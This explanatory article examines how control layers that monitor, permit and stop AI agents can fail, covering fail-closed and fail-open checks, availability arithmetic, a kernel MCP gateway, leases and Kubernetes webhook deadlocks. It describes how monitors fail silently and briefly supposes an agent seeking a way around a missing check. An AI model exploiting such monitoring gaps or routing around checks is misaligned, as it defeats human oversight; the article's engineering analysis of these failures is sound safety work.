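# Fault tolerance and single points of failure in the control layer for AI agents

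## What the control layer does and how it can fail

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools to search files, run code, send messages or pay bills. Organisations that run many agents usually place a shared layer of software and people between the agents and the systems they act on. This *control layer* monitors the agents, grants them permissions, checks their proposed actions and can stop them. Vendors tend to call it a "control plane", which IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* defines as the system that "deploys, operates, monitors and governs AI agents across an organization".

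The control layer can itself break, and because the agents share it, one fault can affect all of them at once. Engineers call a component whose failure alone stops or corrupts a whole system a *single point of failure*. In contrast, *Fault tolerance and fault isolation*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines fault tolerance as the ability to withstand the failure of a subsystem and remain available. Much of the vocabulary below comes from AWS's guidance to customers. People disagree about how to achieve fault tolerance in a layer whose job includes refusing actions.

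### One payment from proposal to execution

IBM gives procurement as a typical use of agents: one agent gathers vendors' estimates, another evaluates the prices, and a third submits approvals. Suppose a fourth agent then has to pay the chosen supplier's $18,000 invoice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design for the controls this agent would meet and traces one action through them. The paper's example is retrieving a quarterly report, but a payment would pass through the same parts, though more would be at stake.

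The control layer has to establish whose authority the agent is acting on. A finance clerk may have given the job to a planning agent, which passed it to the payment agent. In Tallam's design, each link in this chain passes on less authority than it holds, and the payment agent's effective authority is the intersection of all the permission sets in the chain, minus any expired permissions. If the clerk may pay any invoice up to $25,000, and the planner passed on only the right to pay approved suppliers up to $20,000, the agent can pay this invoice but not one from an unapproved supplier. An identity service then issues short-lived credentials for the resulting permissions, which the agent presents to other systems.

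The next step is the policy decision, in which a policy engine compares the proposed payment with the organisation's rules and returns an answer. One such decision on one action is a *check*. Tallam argues that the engine needs the agent's plan and a history of the session as well as the request, because steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Changing a supplier's bank details and paying a supplier are both routine, but an agent that does both within a minute may be paying a fraudster. Besides allowing or refusing the action, Tallam's engine can pause it, defer it, modify its details, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, or roll back something that has already happened.

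A decision has no effect until a component, called the *enforcement point*, applies it to the action. In this example, the enforcement point might be a gateway that every call to the bank has to pass through. The company can block a call within its own systems, but once the call has left them, somebody has to get the money back. Tallam distributes enforcement over the network, the identity service, the machine on which the agent runs and the data stores. Enforcement takes from under a millisecond for a network rule to seconds for a fine-grained check on data. Since the agent's actions take from about 100 milliseconds to several seconds, a check can easily take longer than the action it checks.

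A monitor looks for suspicious behaviour, including behaviour that no written rule covers, and can do so before or after an action. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs both kinds of monitor on its own research agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an online monitor checks every action before execution, and an offline monitor analyses the activity afterwards. Only an online monitor could prevent the payment.

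A person has to approve payments above some amount. Tallam warns against rules that attach approval to a named action. If the rule covers "pay invoice", an agent may achieve the same effect by issuing a refund, without triggering a request for approval. Tying approval to the underlying capability (sending money out of the company) prevents this. Approval can also delay payments. An approver who works forty hours a week is available 24% of the time, and payments that need approval have to queue at other times.

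The log records who acted, under what authority, under which rule and with what result. In Tallam's version, the control layer signs each record and chains it to the others so that deletions can be detected. Tallam also requires the log to represent a missing record differently from an action that never happened. Without that distinction, an investigator who finds no entry for the invoice cannot tell whether the agent left it unpaid or paid it during a gap in the log.

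The stop command halts one agent or all of them by ending their processes, revoking their credentials or closing the gateway. People use it when other things are already going wrong, so it should depend on as few of those things as possible. For example, a stop command that works by editing permissions in the identity service won't work when that service is down. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us east 1*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, makes the same point about recovery plans, which are less likely to succeed if they rely on management systems that are failing.

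### Control plane and data plane

The term "control plane" comes from networking. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that a router's data plane does its main work, moving packets of data according to rules, while its control plane creates and distributes those rules. AWS extended both terms to cloud services in general. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes the control plane as the machinery for making changes to a system and getting them to where they take effect, and the data plane as the routine work of existing resources. It gives the example of EC2, AWS's service for renting out virtual servers. To launch a server, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, allocate a network interface, prepare storage, generate credentials, install security rules, record the results and send out the configuration. Once the server is running, the data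 plane routes its packets and reads and writes its storage.

AWS expects control planes to fail more often than data planes, chiefly because they have more moving parts, even though data planes often handle orders of magnitude more operations. AWS's *Data and control planes for zonal shift* describes control planes as optimised for consistent data and data planes as optimised for availability. AWS adds that control planes are more likely to malfunction when the wider system is already impaired. It bases these claims on complexity and gives no failure rates to support them.

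AWS recommends keeping the control plane and data plane separate, so that the data plane can keep working with what it already has when the control plane fails. This property is called static stability. AWS also tells customers not to let a data plane depend on a control plane, especially during recovery. In IBM's account of agents, the agents are in the data plane, and the control plane above them enforces permissions before actions run. An agent that needs permission for every action is therefore deliberately designed with the dependency that AWS warns against.

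These terms only partly fit an agent control layer, though. By AWS's definition, changing a payment limit is control-plane work, while checking a payment against that limit is data-plane work. So the expectation of frequent failure applies most directly to the parts of the layer that deploy agents, edit rules and grant permissions. How likely the check on each action is to fail depends largely on its design. A gateway that compares an amount with a locally stored number is very simple. The core of Tallam's engine reached decisions in single-digit microseconds in a reference implementation, but the full design draws on the delegation chain, the plan, the session history and a store of rules, and then coordinates four kinds of enforcement. The full engine therefore has the traffic of a data plane and nearly the complexity of a control plane.

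### Four ways to fail

A control can crash, respond late, decide wrongly or fail silently. The payment agent meets something different in each case.

If a control crashes, the agent's request for permission returns an error or no answer. To the agent, this looks much like any other broken tool, and someone must decide in advance what happens next. A control is *fail-closed* if it refuses an action when the check cannot be completed, and *fail-open* if it allows the action. Tallam's design is fail-closed by default. If an enforcement system that the action waits on cannot do its part, the action does not proceed, and the engine rolls back whatever the other systems have already done. For low-stakes actions, an organisation may let part of the enforcement finish after the action and reverse the action if that part fails.

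Delay is harder to handle, because a slow check looks the same as a crashed one until a time limit runs out. The system then applies the rule for a crash. The length of the time limit is therefore a safety setting, even if an engineer chose it for performance reasons. A delay after the enforcement point creates a different danger. If the bank has made the payment but its confirmation is late, an agent that tries again may pay twice.

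A wrong decision reaches the agent as a well-formed answer. If somebody mistypes the limit as $2,000, the engine refuses a legitimate invoice, and if they mistype it as $200,000, the engine approves payments that should have gone to a person. Time limits and fail-closed settings don't catch these errors because the check still completes. The control layer can also take a wrong action itself, such as sending a stop command that halts healthy agents.

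In a silent failure, the agent gets no signal that a control has stopped working. The payment still goes through while the monitor reads an empty feed, or while a policy engine that has loaded an empty rules file approves every request, and people keep relying on the broken control. AWS describes a related problem called "gray failures", software bugs that a load balancer (the component that distributes requests among servers) cannot detect in its health checks and so does not handle cleanly. The choice between fail-open and fail-closed makes no difference here either, because both settings take effect only after something detects that the check failed.

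Whether it is safe to fail closed depends on the action and on when the check fails. Refusing an action is safe only if it leaves the governed system in a *safe state*, a condition it can stay in without causing harm, which is not always "off". An unpaid invoice can usually wait a day, so refusing to pay it is the cautious choice. But a payroll run that stops halfway is worse than one that never began, and an agent that adjusts the cooling of a server hall may have no harmless way to stop.

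### The arithmetic of availability

AWS's *Availability* measures how reliable a system is by the percentage of time in which it performs its agreed function. At 99.9%, a part may be down for 8 hours and 45 minutes a year, or about 8.8 hours. Where a system cannot work without several independent parts, AWS calls each of them a hard dependency and multiplies their availabilities:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

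Suppose the payment needs five components, each available 99.9% of the time: the identity service, the policy engine, the gateway, the online monitor and a log that must accept an entry before any money moves. All five are available together 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, of the time. Payments therefore stop for about 44 hours a year, although no component is down for more than nine.

Redundant copies increase availability. If either of two copies can do the job, the pair fails only when both are down. If each is down 0.1% of the time, the pair's availability is 1 − (0.001 × 0.001) = 99.9999%, or about 32 seconds of downtime a year. This calculation holds only if the copies fail independently, and two copies of one program with the same bug do not.

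| Arrangement (each part at 99.9%) | Availability | Downtime a year |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Five parts, all of them necessary | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two independent copies, either sufficient | 99.9999% | 32 seconds |
| Five necessary parts, each with two independent copies | 99.9995% | 2.6 minutes |

AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns against reading such results too literally. It points out that the inputs are estimates, that parts often do better than their stated figures, and that a system with two or three dependencies at 99.99% can still reach 99.99% itself. It therefore treats the product as a rough order of magnitude, but still concludes that a system with fewer dependencies is less likely to fail.

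Availability figures have two further limitations for a control layer. First, a check that is set to fail open drops out of the availability multiplication. It becomes what AWS calls a soft dependency, whose absence the system can tolerate for a while. Payments continue during an outage, but they go unchecked. Second, uptime figures mostly reflect crashes and delays. AWS offers an alternative measure, successful responses divided by valid requests, but a policy engine that approved everything because its rules had failed to load could still score 100%.

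### One layer over many agents

Figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 show the scale at which one control layer can operate. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August, all under the online monitor. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion of their decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000.

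A billion decisions a month is about 1.3 million an hour, of which the monitor would block about 29. If the monitor stopped for an hour, a fail-closed rule would halt 30,000 agents, nearly all of them doing unobjectionable work. A fail-open rule would let 1.3 million decisions take effect unchecked, including the roughly 29 that the monitor would have blocked. The hourly figures are averages based on a company's own account, and the billion is a lower bound. A blocked decision was also not necessarily dangerous, and the count doesn't measure how bad the worst of the 29 might have been.

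Sharing a monitor means that agents lose monitoring at the same time, not that each loses it more often. If each of the 30,000 agents had its own independent monitor, available 99.9% of the time, about 30 agents would be without one at any given moment, and each agent would be without one for 8.8 hours a year. With one shared monitor of the same quality, each agent would still be without a monitor for 8.8 hours a year, but all 30,000 would be without it at once. An organisation can work around 30 idle or unwatched agents far more easily than around 30,000. A wrong rule in a shared layer also affects every agent at once, from the moment it loads.

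A silent failure might also escape notice. At Anthropic's figure of one block in 47,000 decisions, an agent running continuously would be blocked about once in six weeks, so a record with no blocks would look normal for any single agent. If blocks stopped entirely across the whole platform, that ought to be noticeable within an hour or so. But if a monitor lost only the ability to recognise one rare kind of action, the total number of blocks would hardly change.

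### Four views and three questions

There are four views on how to build a control layer so that its failure does little harm. The first is that an agent should do nothing the control layer cannot check, so the agent stops when a check cannot run. The second is that agents should be allowed to continue through an outage within fixed limits, for example on permissions that expire unless the control layer renews them. The third is that control should be spread over several parts, so that no single part can stop or corrupt the whole. The fourth is that every added control can also fail, so fewer and simpler controls would do less damage. An organisation can combine these approaches, for example by stopping payments during an outage but letting searches continue.

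The disagreement depends largely on three questions of fact. The first is how much harm control layers do when they fail. If they do little, there is little reason to have fewer controls or to let agents run without them. The second is what agents do when a check is down. An agent that keeps to its task or waits is a better candidate for running through an outage than one that looks for a way around the missing check. The third is whether copies fail together. If one cause can take down all the parts among which an organisation has divided control, dividing it gives much less protection than it would if the parts failed independently.

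## The case for stopping agents when a check cannot run

The argument for failing closed predates AI agents by about half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for mechanisms that stop users of a shared computer from reading or changing each other's data. The case for stopping agents rests mainly on two of them, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation.

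Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a listed condition permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, point out that the designers of a large system will overlook some things. A file they overlook stays closed under this principle, whereas it would be open in a system that only lists what to refuse.

They also compare the effects of mistakes in building the mechanism. A mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to fail by refusing requests, which people notice quickly because somebody can't do their work. One that looks for forbidden requests tends to fail by allowing them, which can go unnoticed because nobody complains about having too much access. In the invoice example, an unpaid supplier will phone the finance department, but a payment that should have had a manager's approval may come to light only in an audit.

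Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about design and implementation errors also applies to outages. When a fail-closed policy engine crashes, work stops and somebody investigates, but if the engine fails open, payments keep going through unchecked and nothing looks wrong.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They are sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the person's authority may have changed. Refusing by default needs complete mediation because it protects only the routes that pass through the check. If an agent can also reach the bank by an unchecked route, an outage of the check stops legitimate payments but leaves that route open.

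*Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of slides for a university course on computer security, reproduces the original page. Other principles on that page support rival views of the control layer. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping designs small and simple, because ordinary use doesn't reveal the errors in a protection mechanism. "Separation of privilege" means requiring two keys, held separately, so that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection.

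### Governed MCP

Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, applies both principles to agents' tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format in which agents ask for tools. Son, an independent researcher, put a gateway for these requests inside the kernel (the most privileged part) of an experimental operating system called Anima OS. The agents run in a sandbox above the gateway and cannot alter it or skip it. Each call goes through these steps in order, and a refusal at any of the checks is final:

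| Step | What it does | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Rejects malformed requests and unknown tools | 0.10 microseconds |
| Trust tier | Compares the agent's trust level with the level the tool requires | 1.15 microseconds |
| Rate limit | Caps how often an agent can call a tool | 0.02 microseconds |
| Pre-filter | Searches the request for known attack phrases and encodings | 7.50 microseconds |
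| ProbeLogits | Uses a language model to judge whether the action is dangerous | 358 milliseconds |
| Constitutional check | Applies 12 fixed rules | 1.83 microseconds |
| Audit log | Records the decision in a tamper-evident chain | 0.73 microseconds |

The ProbeLogits step accounts for almost all the delay. The gateway prompts a language model with the question of whether the action is dangerous, then reads the scores the model assigns to "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the next word instead of waiting for a written answer. It turns the difference between the scores into a confidence. If "Dangerous" scores higher and the confidence is above 0.90, the gateway refuses the call. If the confidence is between 0.70 and 0.90, it logs a warning and lets the call through.

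The gateway refuses a tool call if the model has not loaded, has run out of working memory or has locked up. Every tool call has to pass this step, so a model failure blocks tool calls from every agent on the system until the model recovers. The design is therefore stricter when the model is unavailable than when it is not certain. The gateway allows a call that the model rates dangerous with a confidence of 0.85, but refuses a harmless file read if the model is down.

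Son's test results explain why he doesn't fall back on the other checks during an outage. He wrote and labelled 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous. The full gateway blocked 30 of the dangerous calls and wrongly refused 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, the remaining checks blocked only 10 of the 37, so a gateway that relied on them during an outage would have let through nearly three-quarters of the dangerous calls in this test. The test is small, and Son ran it on his own system. He says outside attackers have not yet tried the gateway in a formal study.

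This protection delays every call, even when nothing has failed. The 358-millisecond figure comes from running the model under an ordinary operating system. On Anima OS itself, with a different set of prompts, the average was 2.6 seconds. The model handles one request at a time, which limits the gateway to about 2.8 calls a second at the faster speed. If ten agents make requests at once, the last waits about 3.6 seconds. The research agents that Anthropic described made at least 370 decisions a second between them, and checking them all would take about 130 such models.

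A shared check that fails closed also lets an attacker stop every agent by crashing or overloading the model. Saltzer and Schroeder mention users who can crash a system and so deny others authorised access. Son's rate limit offers some defence against floods of calls.

Two details of the design weaken the original argument, and the first affects whether people notice refusals. Son writes that the gateway logs every decision, but in his printed algorithm the refusal for a missing model is the only one it does not log. The agents' owners would still see the work stop, but an investigator would find no record of what the agents had tried to do.

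The other issue is complete mediation. Son counted 59 routes by which programs can reach the rest of the system. The gateway covers 43 of them, and ten more need no check. The remaining six, which include fetching data and sending messages, bypass the gateway for now. Sandboxed agents use a different interface, but the fail-closed rule has no effect on these six routes. Son withdrew an earlier claim that the gateway covered all of 123 routes.

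### A governance layer for robots

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) applies the same default to agents that control robots. The agent proposes a capability, such as grasping an object. Each capability comes with a declaration of its risk, the permissions it needs and how to undo it. An admission step checks whether the robot may use the capability in its current surroundings. A policy guard then compares the details, such as force and speed, with the rules. It can allow, refuse or escalate the request, or modify it, for example by slowing the arm when people are nearby. While the robot moves, a watcher compares its sensor readings with the limits. If something goes wrong, a recovery manager can pause the robot, retry, return to an earlier safe position or hand over to a person.

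The researchers tested the framework only in simulation, on a robot arm with a mobile base. Over 1,000 trials, the framework intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. Once the robot was moving, the watcher missed 38.7% of violations and about three-quarters of cases where a person came too close.

The overall miss rate largely reflects the simulation's settings. The simulated watcher noticed each violation with a preset probability, between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the surroundings, and these probabilities averaged 0.60. The 61.3% detection rate is about what those settings would produce, so it is little evidence of how well a real watcher would do. When the researchers set the probability to 1.0 everywhere, detection rose to 96.4%. They kept it lower in the main trials because they expect a more sensitive watcher to raise more false alarms.

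Failing closed would not have prevented these misses, because the watcher was still running.

Qin and colleagues' framework halts all actions if its governance layer crashes or stops responding. They warn that halting may itself cause failures in time-critical operations, and they propose redundancy and a watchdog (a separate monitor for the governance layer) as future work. For control loops that run faster than once a millisecond, they would leave safety to the robot's own controller or to hardware. None of their experiments crashes the governance layer, so they did not measure how often halting would do harm.

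### Where stopping is safe

Saltzer and Schroeder call a wrong refusal "a safe situation". This is usually true for stored information, because a file that nobody opens doesn't change. But an agent's action is often one step in a sequence, and refusing the next step leaves the sequence partly done.

Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the 1975 list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, but people inside can leave in an emergency. A lock that failed shut in both directions would be deadly in a fire, so the safe default depends on which side of the door a person is on.

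Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's orders from an old database to a new one, and every step needs a check. The agent copies the existing orders, switches the shop's ten servers to the new database one at a time, and then deletes the old copy.

If the check goes down during the copying, stopping only causes a delay, because the shop still runs on the old database. If it goes down after five servers have switched, new orders are going into two databases. The shop may sell the last item in stock twice, and every minute adds records that somebody will have to merge by hand. Finishing or reversing the switch would end the problem, but both require actions that a fail-closed layer blocks. If the check goes down just before the deletion, stopping is right again, because nobody could undo the deletion.

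Databases partly solve this with *transactions*, groups of changes that the database either completes or cancels as a whole. If an agent halts in the middle of one, the database restores the earlier state without needing approval from the control layer. But a database transaction can't cover switching ten servers. The control layer could instead check the whole switch before it begins, then let the agent either finish or reverse it without further approval. This weakens complete mediation, because a single decision then covers many actions and the agent might go wrong partway through.

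How the agent stops also matters. If Son's gateway fails to restore the agent's working memory after a check, it shuts down the agent's session, and only the audit log survives, without the agent's record of the conversation. A replacement agent would have to work out from the log how many servers had already switched.

A moving robot is harder to stop safely, because nothing automatically undoes its effects on the physical world. Cutting the power to an arm may make it drop what it is holding, while freezing it may keep a person pinned. Qin and colleagues give "release and retract" as the way to undo a grasp, but releasing an object is dangerous when somebody's foot is underneath. In their simulation, only 53.3% of rollbacks succeeded, partly because some capabilities could not be reversed. Waiting for a check is also risky, because a robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second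 covers half a metre in 358 milliseconds.

An automated vehicle that can't or shouldn't finish its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle may stop in its lane or leave the traffic first. At level 3, the system may rely on a person to take over, but at level 4 it has to be able to reach the condition by itself.

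The word "minimal" implies that some risk remains. A car can stop quickly in a motorway lane, but other cars may hit it. The hard shoulder is safer, but to get there the car needs its sensors, steering and brakes to work for several more seconds. Engineers therefore have to design the stopping manoeuvre in advance, using parts that will still work after the fault. For an agent, the equivalent would be a short, pre-approved sequence of actions that ends in a safe state. Permission for that sequence cannot depend on the check that has just failed.

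The case for stopping an agent when a check cannot run still holds for actions that the agent hasn't begun and that can wait. It is much weaker for actions already under way. People who think agents should instead continue within limits start from a similar distinction, and sort actions by whether anyone can reverse them.

### Checks that block their own repair

A fail-closed check can also block the actions needed to restore it. This happens in Kubernetes, widely used software that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Before a cluster accepts a change, it can send the request to an *admission webhook*, a separate server that approves, alters or rejects it. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, a setting determines what happens if the webhook times out or returns an error. The cluster rejects the request under the default setting, "Fail", and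 accepts it under "Ignore".

A webhook often runs on the same cluster it checks. If the machine running it breaks, the cluster tries to start a new copy elsewhere. Starting a copy is a change, so the webhook must approve it. If no copy is running and the setting is "Fail", the cluster rejects the new copy, and the webhook stays down until a person intervenes.

Kubernetes warns of several such deadlocks. In one of its examples, a webhook admits only applications that carry a certain label, but the webhook's own application doesn't carry it. Nobody notices until a machine fails and the webhook rejects its own replacement. In another, two webhooks check each other, and if both go down together, neither can start. A webhook may also check changes to the networking or storage software it depends on.

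Other faults can spread in the same way. When part of a cluster fails, Kubernetes marks the affected applications as unavailable so that traffic goes elsewhere. Each of these updates may need the webhook's approval, and a large failure can produce so many that the webhook times out, which delays the rerouting. OPA Gatekeeper is a policy checker that runs on Kubernetes. Its manual page *Failing Closed* likewise warns that the fail-closed setting can leave a cluster unable to heal itself automatically.

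The Kubernetes documentation's remedy is to exempt the webhook's own part of the cluster and core system components from its checks. For webhooks that alter requests, Kubernetes recommends the failure setting "Ignore" and a separate check on the final result. If the webhook fails, requests that already comply with the rules can still proceed, and the final check can reject the others. That check also needs a failure setting, so the problem remains, but in a smaller component.

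These exemptions conflict with complete mediation, which explicitly covers recovery and maintenance. Anyone who can enter the exempt area can act there unchecked, so Kubernetes also advises limiting access to it. In a control layer for AI agents, the repair route has to be open only to people.

If nobody has prepared such a route, operators will probably make one during the outage. In iximiuz Labs' training exercise *Lesson in Kubelings*, the student repairs a cluster where a broken webhook blocks the changes needed for recovery. The hint's "fastest safe fix" is to switch the setting from "Fail" to "Ignore", or to delete the webhook if it is broken and nobody owns it, and either change takes a single command.

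An operator in that position has good reasons to type it. The outage is visible and customers are complaining, while the harm the check prevents may not happen that day. Repairing the webhook may take hours, but switching it off restores service at once. Afterwards the cluster works normally, so nothing reminds anyone to turn the check back on. The exercise shows what one course teaches, and is not evidence of how often operators do this. But if operators do, a system its designers meant to fail closed fails open, without the limits the designers might have set if they had planned for it.

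People who notice refusals act to end them, and the quickest way to do that is to remove the check. This weakens the argument that refusals are safe because people notice them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets human oversight requirements only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that only cuts the power would not meet this requirement if losing power left the system in an unsafe state.

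Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Neither article states that a system must stop when its oversight fails, so a provider could comply by failing closed or by switching to a backup check and carrying on.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the high-risk obligations, in the chapter that contains both articles, will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. These systems include those used for hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, so an agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not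 count as high-risk. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the law firm CMS gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

The law on robots is less clear. The National Law Review lists machinery among the products with the later date. But AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the May 2026 provisional agreement exempted AI in machinery from being regulated under both the AI Act and the EU's separate Machinery Regulation at once. If the final law kept that exemption, the rules on how a factory robot must stop may come mainly from the Machinery Regulation.

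## The case for letting agents continue through a control outage

Static stability lets a cloud service keep running when its control plane fails. AWS's guidance for companies that run AI agents extends the idea to the agents themselves. An agent that already has permission to do a job would continue it while the control layer was down, within limits people had set beforehand.

### Static stability in a cloud service

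AWS's virtual servers show how static stability works. Each physical machine in EC2 keeps a local copy of everything it needs to route packets for the virtual servers it hosts. If the control plane fails, customers can't launch new servers and the machine stops receiving updates, but existing traffic keeps flowing. A virtual server can even reboot without the control plane, according to AWS's *Static stability*.

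The drawback is that the local copy goes out of date. AWS acknowledges that a machine may miss new security group rules, which control the traffic a server accepts. If a customer tries to block an attacker's address during the outage, the machine may keep accepting traffic from it.

A statically stable service also needs spare capacity. AWS spreads many of its services over three Availability Zones, which are groups of data centres that don't share power, and gives them 50% more capacity than they need. A service that needs 300 servers would run 450, with 150 in each zone. Each zone normally does 100 servers' worth of work. If one zone fails, the other two can each do 150 servers' worth without anyone launching more servers.

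Launching replacements after the failure would be cheaper, but recovery would then depend on the control plane, which AWS advises against. AWS's *Rely on the data plane and not the control plane during recovery* uses the example of Route 53, which directs users to the right internet address. Route 53's data plane can steer traffic according to health checks, but editing the routing policy requires the control plane, so a recovery plan shouldn't include editing that policy. For emergency access, AWS's *Appendix A*, part of its guide to isolating faults, recommends keeping the credentials of a ready-made emergency user in a vault, because creating the user during the failure, or giving an existing user administrator rights, would need the control plane.

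A large outage in October 2025 tested the design. A fault in the system that manages addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database, disrupted many other services in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that customers had trouble launching EC2 servers for about 14 hours, while servers that were already running stayed healthy.

### AWS's guidance for agents

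*Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination*, a page in the Agentic AI Lens, AWS's recommendations for building agent systems, says agents should finish their current work during a brief control plane outage. It warns that a failing control plane "takes every agent with it" and recommends running the coordinating software in several Availability Zones. It also recommends saving each workflow's state in durable storage so that a restarted coordinator can identify which steps are finished. Agents should send regular heartbeats, short messages showing that they are still running, and the coordinator should reassign the tasks of agents that stop sending them.

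AWS also tells customers to avoid designs that need constant contact with the control plane. A gateway that refuses every call it cannot check is such a design. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, instead requires that no action proceed without explicit permission if the component that makes decisions crashes, times out or loses its connection. Faramesh can reuse an earlier decision, but only for the same action under the same policy and in the same state, so permission to pay one invoice wouldn't cover the next.

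The security part of the Lens is closer to Faramesh. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* calls for a policy check before every tool call. Its more advanced designs use a gateway that refuses calls by default, and high-risk changes wait for a person's approval.

A company can follow both parts of the Lens if coordination fails while checking still works. Suppose one component assigns invoices to a payment agent and another checks its payments. If the assigning component goes down, the agent can finish its current invoice with every call still checked. If the checking component goes down, AWS's advice to finish work in hand conflicts with its advice to check every call. The page on resilient control planes doesn't resolve this conflict because it covers coordination but not safety checks. It also doesn't define a "brief" outage.

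### Checking against a local copy

AWS's permission service, Identity and Access Management (IAM), shows how a check can keep working during an outage. IAM authorises every operation customers perform on AWS. A single control plane in Northern Virginia holds the rules for all the commercial regions and sends each region a read-only copy. If a region loses contact with Virginia, AWS can still authorise requests there using the local copy. Customers can also obtain new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours, though they may be unable to add, change or remove permissions.

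This design keeps most of what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted from complete mediation. Every request still goes through a check, but the check may use outdated rules.

Some controls are easier to keep running through an outage than others. A payment limit and a list of approved suppliers fit in a small file, which every gateway can store. A session history is harder to copy because each action changes it. A monitor that uses a language model can have backup copies, but each needs its own computing power, and the monitor's past approvals can't replace a judgement about a new action. A stored file can't replace a manager's approval either. If an agent continues through an outage, gateways may therefore enforce its written rules while no monitor or manager checks for behaviour that the rules don't cover.

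Local checks also have trouble with limits that several agents share. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents that each have permission to buy one item. Both stay within their own limits, but together they buy two when the company wanted one. The paper proposes reserving the purchase for one agent before it acts. Before an outage, the control layer could divide a shared budget among the agents. Ten agents with $5,000 each can't spend more than $50,000 between them, however long the outage lasts.

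### Leases

The simplest way to keep agents working is to fail open, as Google decided to do with one policy check after an outage. But agents could then act unchecked throughout a control outage. A *lease*, a permission that expires at a set time unless the control layer renews it, limits how long they can do so.

The idea comes from file storage. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, wanted computers to keep local copies of files from a central server without ever using an outdated one. In their design, the server gives a computer a lease on a file and doesn't change the file during the lease without that computer's approval. In one example, a computer with a ten-second lease on a program can use its own copy again five seconds later without checking with the server. Before installing a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If it can't reach one, it waits until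 that lease expires.

In these terms, a check on every action is a lease of zero length. Checking every time puts more load on the server, and Gray and Cheriton calculated how much of it a lease removes. If a computer reads files R times a second and can use each lease for t seconds, the number of requests to the server falls by a factor of:

1 + R × t

They measured 0.864 reads a second on their own system, so a ten-second lease cuts the requests by a factor of 9.6. Longer leases brought little further improvement and delayed changes longer whenever a computer became unreachable.

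Gray and Cheriton discuss the Andrew file system, whose prototype checked with the server every time someone opened a file. These checks overloaded the server. The later version let computers use their copies until the server notified them of a change. If the notification didn't get through, a computer could keep using an old file, so the designers added a check every ten minutes to limit how long this could last.

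Gray and Cheriton assumed that a computer holding a lease would stop using it on time. An agent might not, because of a bug or because somebody has manipulated it, so the gateway has to check the expiry time and refuse calls from an agent whose lease has run out.

### A 15-minute lease

Suppose every agent has a 15-minute lease and renews it every five minutes. If a renewal fails, the agent tries again every few seconds. When the control layer goes down, each agent has renewed its lease within the last five minutes, so it has 10 to 15 minutes left.

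An outage of less than 10 minutes stops no agents. Between 10 and 15 minutes, agents stop as their leases run out, and by 15 minutes all of them have stopped. If renewals are evenly spread, a 12-minute outage stops the 40% of agents that had less than 12 minutes left on their leases when it began.

The drawback is that an agent can keep acting when an order to revoke its permission can't reach the gateway. An agent that has just renewed its permission can act for another 15 minutes, and the average is 12.5 minutes.

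With 15-minute leases, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's research platform would work for 12.5 minutes on average during an hour-long outage. They would make about 280,000 unmonitored decisions. The monitor would have blocked about six of these, compared with 29 under a fail-open rule. These estimates assume that agents behave the same way when a check is down, which researchers have tested by breaking checks on purpose.

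The table compares leases of different lengths for the same 30,000 agents, each renewing after a third of the term:

| Lease | Renewed every | Outage that interrupts nobody | Longest an agent can act without renewal | Renewals a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | Under 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 500 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | Under 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 100 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | Under 40 minutes | 1 hour | 25 |
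| 24 hours | 8 hours | Under 16 hours | 24 hours | 1 |

The three-minute lease gives a revoked agent the least time to keep acting, but it would stop work whenever the control layer took a few minutes to restart. It would also produce more messages than checking every action, because an agent would renew its lease every minute, while Anthropic's agents each made a decision about once every 81 seconds. Gray and Cheriton likewise found that a very short lease can be worse than none.

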